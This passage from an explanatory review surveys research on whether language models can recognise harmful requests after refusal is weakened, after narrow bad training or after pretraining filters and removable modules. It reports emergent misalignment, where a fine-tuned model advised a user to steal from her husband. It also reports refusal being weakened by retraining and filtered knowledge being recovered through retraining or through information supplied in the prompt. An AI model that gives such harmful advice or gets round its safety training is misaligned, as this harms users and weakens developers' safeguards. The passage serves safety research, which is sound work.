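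The change appeared at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply, where median retention was 0.38 in the versions with weakened refusal and 0.87 in the others. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and the ones a model went on to answer had moved furthest. With its original cutoff, the probe missed a median of 39 per cent of harmful requests at this position in the weakened versions, compared with at most 3 per cent at the end of the request. A moderation team that reads harm from activations should therefore read it at the end of the request.

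Training also disturbs information unrelated to harm at the end of the prompt. When Cao and colleagues ran the same test with a probe for request length, its retention there fell to 0.58 in the versions with weakened refusal and 0.72 in the others. But the harmfulness probe lost much more where refusal had weakened and less where it hadn't, so it tracked refusal far more closely than the length probe did.

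The near-perfect retention at the end of the request may partly reflect how the requests were worded. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench and the harmless ones from two unrelated collections, so a probe could tell them apart by phrasing. Further training doesn't change the wording of a request, so a probe that relies on wording would keep working. Cao and colleagues found the same contrast between the two positions with requests matched for length and with requests from other sources, although the probe was weaker on the latter. They note that a probe shows what information a model's activations carry but not whether the model uses it.

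A more direct test would be to ask the further-trained models whether requests are harmful, using pairs that differ in harm but not in phrasing. Researchers should also run this test on models that have lost their harmful-generation weights and then regained some ability to generate harmful content. Orgad and colleagues measured only the harmful answers of their retrained models, so we don't know whether or how detection and explanation changed.

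### When narrow bad training spreads

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. In one example from Orgad and colleagues, a model trained on bad medical advice told a user fed up with their husband to steal from him. In an early abstract of *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism*, they attributed this effect to the compact set of weights behind harmful generation. If many kinds of harm depend on the same few weights, training that changes those weights for one kind of harm will also affect the others.

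To test the idea, the researchers scored weights on bad medical advice, reckless advice about extreme sports or risky financial advice. They removed those weights, trained the model on one of the three subjects and asked it ordinary open-ended questions. GPT-4o rated the answers, and only coherent, badly misaligned answers unrelated to the training subject counted. Removing the weights substantially reduced these answers. For example, the model that had recommended theft suggested couples therapy after the removal. In most conditions, the removal worked about as well when the weights had been scored on a different subject from the training. Removing the same number of random weights did not help.

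On questions from the training data, the cut models still gave the bad advice about as strongly as models without the cut. So the cut limited how far the behaviour spread but did not stop the models from learning it. It sometimes had side effects, including a significant loss of coding ability in Qwen-14B after the cut based on extreme sports.

This is good evidence that the three kinds of bad advice spread through some of the same weights, but those weights came from bad advice, not from answers to harmful requests. In the revised study, the researchers tested the link to harmful generation directly by removing the harmful-generation weights and then training the models on each kind of bad advice. This reduced the spread only occasionally, and by much less than before. The two problems therefore seem to depend on largely different weights, so the original explanation was too broad, and Orgad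 and colleagues now treat the problems as distinct.

Zhao and colleagues suggest another cause. Refusal signals are similar across kinds of harm, so training a model to accept one kind of unsafe request could weaken its refusal of all of them. This might well explain why models trained on harmful requests become generally compliant. It does less to explain the bad advice, because an aligned model would normally answer an ordinary question about a marriage anyway. Something other than the loss of refusal must have made the answer bad.

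## Models trained with less or more harmful text

The pruned, steered and retrained models were all modified after pre-training. Developers can also intervene earlier, by choosing the pre-training text. If removing all harmful text also leaves a model unable to recognise harm, then a moderation team can't rely on filtering alone to get a model that detects harm without generating it.

### Filtering out toxic text

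*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of removing offensive language from training data. The researchers trained 28 models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion weights, on different versions of two public text collections, C4 and the Pile. For some versions they removed toxic documents, which an automatic classifier had rated as likely to contain profanity, insults, threats or attacks on a group. They tried cutoffs from 0.95 down to 0.3 on the classifier's scale of 0 to 1.

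To measure toxic generation, they gave the models openings that tend to draw out toxic text and checked how toxic the continuations were. To measure identification, they trained each model further on labelled examples of offensive and inoffensive text, then tested it on new examples. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on all of C4.

| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation |
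|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

The abilities to identify and generate harmful text rose and fell together, but generation changed about ten times as much. With the strictest filter, most of the loss in identification came from two deliberately difficult test sets, where scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. Scores on the other two sets fell by less than two points. Having less training text doesn't explain the loss, because identification improved by 1.8 per cent when the researchers instead removed more than half of C4 for being low quality.

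The gap between the ability to identify toxic text and the ability to write it is probably smaller than it looks, because every model was specifically trained before the test to identify such text but not to write it. A model that rarely writes insults may still be able to, and a little training might reveal that ability. These results are therefore better evidence that filtering weakens recognition than that it removes the ability to write toxic text.

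### Adding toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to the training data instead. They expected this to give models a cleaner internal representation of toxicity, for a geometric reason. A model has to represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts can't all be perpendicular. Three concepts that share a plane can lie along lines 60 degrees apart, which gives every pair a cosine of 0.5. But if one concept is rare in the training data, separating it from the others helps the model little, and its direction may end up only 20 degrees from that of a common concept. Their cosine is then 0.94, so steering against the rare concept also suppresses most of the common one.

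The researchers checked this in a tiny network that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. For each pattern, they took the largest cosine with any other, ignoring the sign. The average of these values can't fall below

√((12 − 4) / ((12 − 1) × 4)) ≈ 0.43

In the trained networks, well-represented patterns averaged about 0.8. Rare patterns started higher and dropped towards that level as the researchers added examples of them.

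They then trained models with about 1 billion weights, from an earlier generation of the Olmo family, on a fixed amount of text from C4. They added between 0 and 25 per cent of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The models identified toxic statements better as the amount of 4chan text increased. Probes for toxicity were also more accurate with 25 per cent of 4chan text than with none, but only by about one percentage point on average. The gain was more noticeable among the most accurate attention heads, which the researchers used for steering.

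Suppressing toxic output also became easier. In this table, toxicity is scored from 0 to 100. The last column shows the loss on ordinary text, which rises when an intervention damages the model.

| Training text | Intervention | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
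| 10% toxic | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean | Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% toxic | Preference optimisation | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without any intervention, the model trained on toxic text generated more of it than the clean model. After weak steering it generated less, with almost the same side effects. Its advantage is less consistent under heavier steering. If we compare the medium and strong settings that did similar damage, the model trained on toxic text was much less toxic on one set of prompts and slightly more toxic on the other. When Li and colleagues steered both models strongly, the loss of the model trained on toxic text rose to 3.23. This is hard to reconcile with the geometric explanation, which predicts fewer side effects. The results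 for preference optimisation are more convincing, because toxicity fell further on both sets of prompts for about the same loss.

Toxicity after steering fell as the share of toxic text in the training data grew to 10 per cent, then started to rise again. The models trained on 4chan were also trained on more text in total, and on more informal conversation. Adding the same amount of text from a polite forum instead would show how much of the benefit came from the toxicity.

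Training on toxic text strengthened both the models' recognition of toxicity and their tendency to generate it, but it also made that generation easier to suppress afterwards with steering. Such a model would suit a moderation team if it could still recognize toxic text after steering. We don't know whether it can, because Li and colleagues report identification only for the models before steering.

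### Removing dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out technical knowledge instead of offensive language. They removed text related to dangerous biology, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.4 per cent of documents in the main stage of training. In the final stage, a more lenient version sent such documents to a classifier, which cleared about half of them.

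The researchers tested the models on public multiple-choice questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46 per cent of the original questions right, so they removed questions that models could guess from the options alone. They also used a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately. On that version the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Filtering had essentially no effect on their general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

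The filtered models' ignorance also lasted through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Orgad and colleagues' pruned models partly recovered harmful generation after 30 examples. The tests measured different things, but it makes sense that the filtered models were harder to retrain, because they had to learn the relevant knowledge, which the pruned models still had.

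O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 training steps is not much for someone who already has the equipment to run a few hundred. Finding good training text may be the bigger obstacle. The harmless benchmark and its accompanying documents reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make.

The researchers got round the filter by putting the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. The filter had removed facts, but not the ability to understand and use them. Adding another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material, stopped the models from answering well even with the abstract. No combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the information.

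In these experiments, O'Brien and colleagues did not ask the models whether a request was dangerous. They also didn't train the models as chat assistants, so there was no refusal to measure. The results with the abstracts are mildly encouraging for detection, since a model that can use a passage it has just read might also be able to apply a written policy on what to flag, though they didn't test that.

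### Recognising an unfamiliar subject

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested recognition, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights and removed either whole medical documents or just the medical tokens within documents. After token removal, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 after document removal. The filtered models scored close to chance on medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

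Probes could still separate medical tokens from others in the filtered models almost as well as in an unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models got larger. Rathi and Radford then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

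Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can recognise a subject it has learned almost nothing about by separating familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. When they tested whether probes could distinguish neurology from infectious disease, the probes did considerably worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one, as we would expect if all medical text were similarly unfamiliar to the filtered models.

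A model may be able to refuse a whole subject because it is unfamiliar, but moderators need finer distinctions. A student's question about vaccines and a request for help with a weapon might be equally unfamiliar to a model that has never read about viruses. Filtering would probably weaken explanation the most. A model that mistakes bone cysts for bacteria can decline a medical question, but it can't tell a reviewer how following bad medical advice could hurt someone. Filtering could therefore preserve refusal and crude detection while removing explanation along with harmful generation.

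### Putting the knowledge in removable parts

Instead of keeping dangerous text away from a model, developers can try to control where the model stores what it learns from that text. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues added small modules to the feed-forward part of every layer, one for each sensitive subject:

output = core + *v* × virology module + *c* × cybersecurity module + …

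Each multiplier is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off. If a batch of training text is about virology, both the core and the virology module process it. Every such batch updates the module, but only some of them (half in the main experiment) update the shared weights. Switching off the module afterwards should remove most of the model's knowledge of virology.

The researchers tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language, in models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights. The results were close to those from training a separate model without each subject, and took about a fifth as much training. The modules also depended less on accurate labels than filtering did. When only half of the training text had labels, models with the modules off predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60 per cent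 of its training. With filtering, the figure was 85 per cent, because unlabelled text on those subjects stayed in the training data. Much of predicting a virology paper is just predicting scientific English, which helps explain why the figure was as high as 60 per cent even with the modules off.

Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could recognise or refuse a dangerous request. They also left open whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation.

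*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that reserves some of a model's weights for the target subject during pre-training, so that developers can erase them later. Unlabelled text on that subject also mostly changed the reserved weights, which is consistent with the result with half the labels missing. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes another method, for models that have already finished pre-training. It adds new "experts", feed-forward parts that process only some of the tokens, moves hazardous knowledge into them and removes them before public release. A light further edit then removes hazardous knowledge left elsewhere in the model. Later training could still improve general ability without restoring much of the hazardous ability.

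With removable modules, a moderation team could also leave the virology module on in its own detector and turn it off in the public chatbot. The detector could then use the full virology knowledge to explain a danger without giving the public access to it. But the detector could still write harmful answers, so the team would have to restrict who can use it.

### Offensive language and technical danger

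These studies seem to disagree about whether a model has to learn about harm to recognise it. The kind of harm may explain much of the disagreement. A model that can recognise a slur already has most of what it needs to write an insult. But a model could recognise a technical danger without knowing how to create it, just as most people know that nerve gas is deadly but very few could make it.

O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish tendencies, such as being toxic or trying to comply with harmful requests, from precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents. They suspect that filtering works well only against precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes filtering as apparently more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Rathi and Radford add that a model trained on filtered text will still have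 been trained on most of the words in a toxic sentence, in other contexts. Toxic text is therefore not unfamiliar to the model in the way that medical text is.

When Longpre and colleagues removed toxic text from the training data, models' ability to recognise toxicity and their tendency to generate it both fell. Both rose when Li and colleagues added toxic text. But they didn't change equally, and even the strictest filter left most of the ability to recognise toxicity intact. Some of that remaining ability may have come from the extra training before the test. A model could also learn that a word is offensive from people objecting to it, without reading many insults.

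Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, built on this last possibility. They had a language model rewrite harmful web pages to explain the risks or the history, and added refusals and moral lessons to the training data. For example, they turned the caption of a lynching photograph into a parent's conversation with a child about racism. Together with filtering and tags on unsafe passages, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on a model with 1.7 billion weights from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent. Since the training included refusals, the drop doesn't show that the model lost the ability to write harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues later found that filtered versions of these models did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered ones, whereas their own models, trained without text on dangerous biology, did.

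There is strong evidence that filtering out technically dangerous text removes the knowledge it contains, but little evidence that models can still recognise dangerous requests afterwards. The best test of recognition used medicine, which isn't harmful, and the models may have detected only that the subject was unfamiliar. Recognising a danger without knowing the method is also easiest when the request is obviously dangerous. A filtered model might flag a question that names a notorious pathogen but miss one about a routine-sounding laboratory step, because recognising the danger there takes some of the same specialist knowledge as creating it.

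The filter's precision also matters here, because a blocklist that removes every document mentioning pathogens removes warnings about them too. Those warnings could teach a model that a subject is dangerous without teaching it any methods. A fair test of the contrast would train matched models on data without insults, without technical instructions, or without the instructions but with the warnings, and then give them all the same training in recognising and in writing each kind of harm.

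The contrast doesn't fully apply to pruning, since Orgad and colleagues' malware-based pruning also reduced hate speech, which hardly depends on technical knowledge. Filtering technical knowledge out of the training data would probably not remove whatever malware and hate speech answers have in common.
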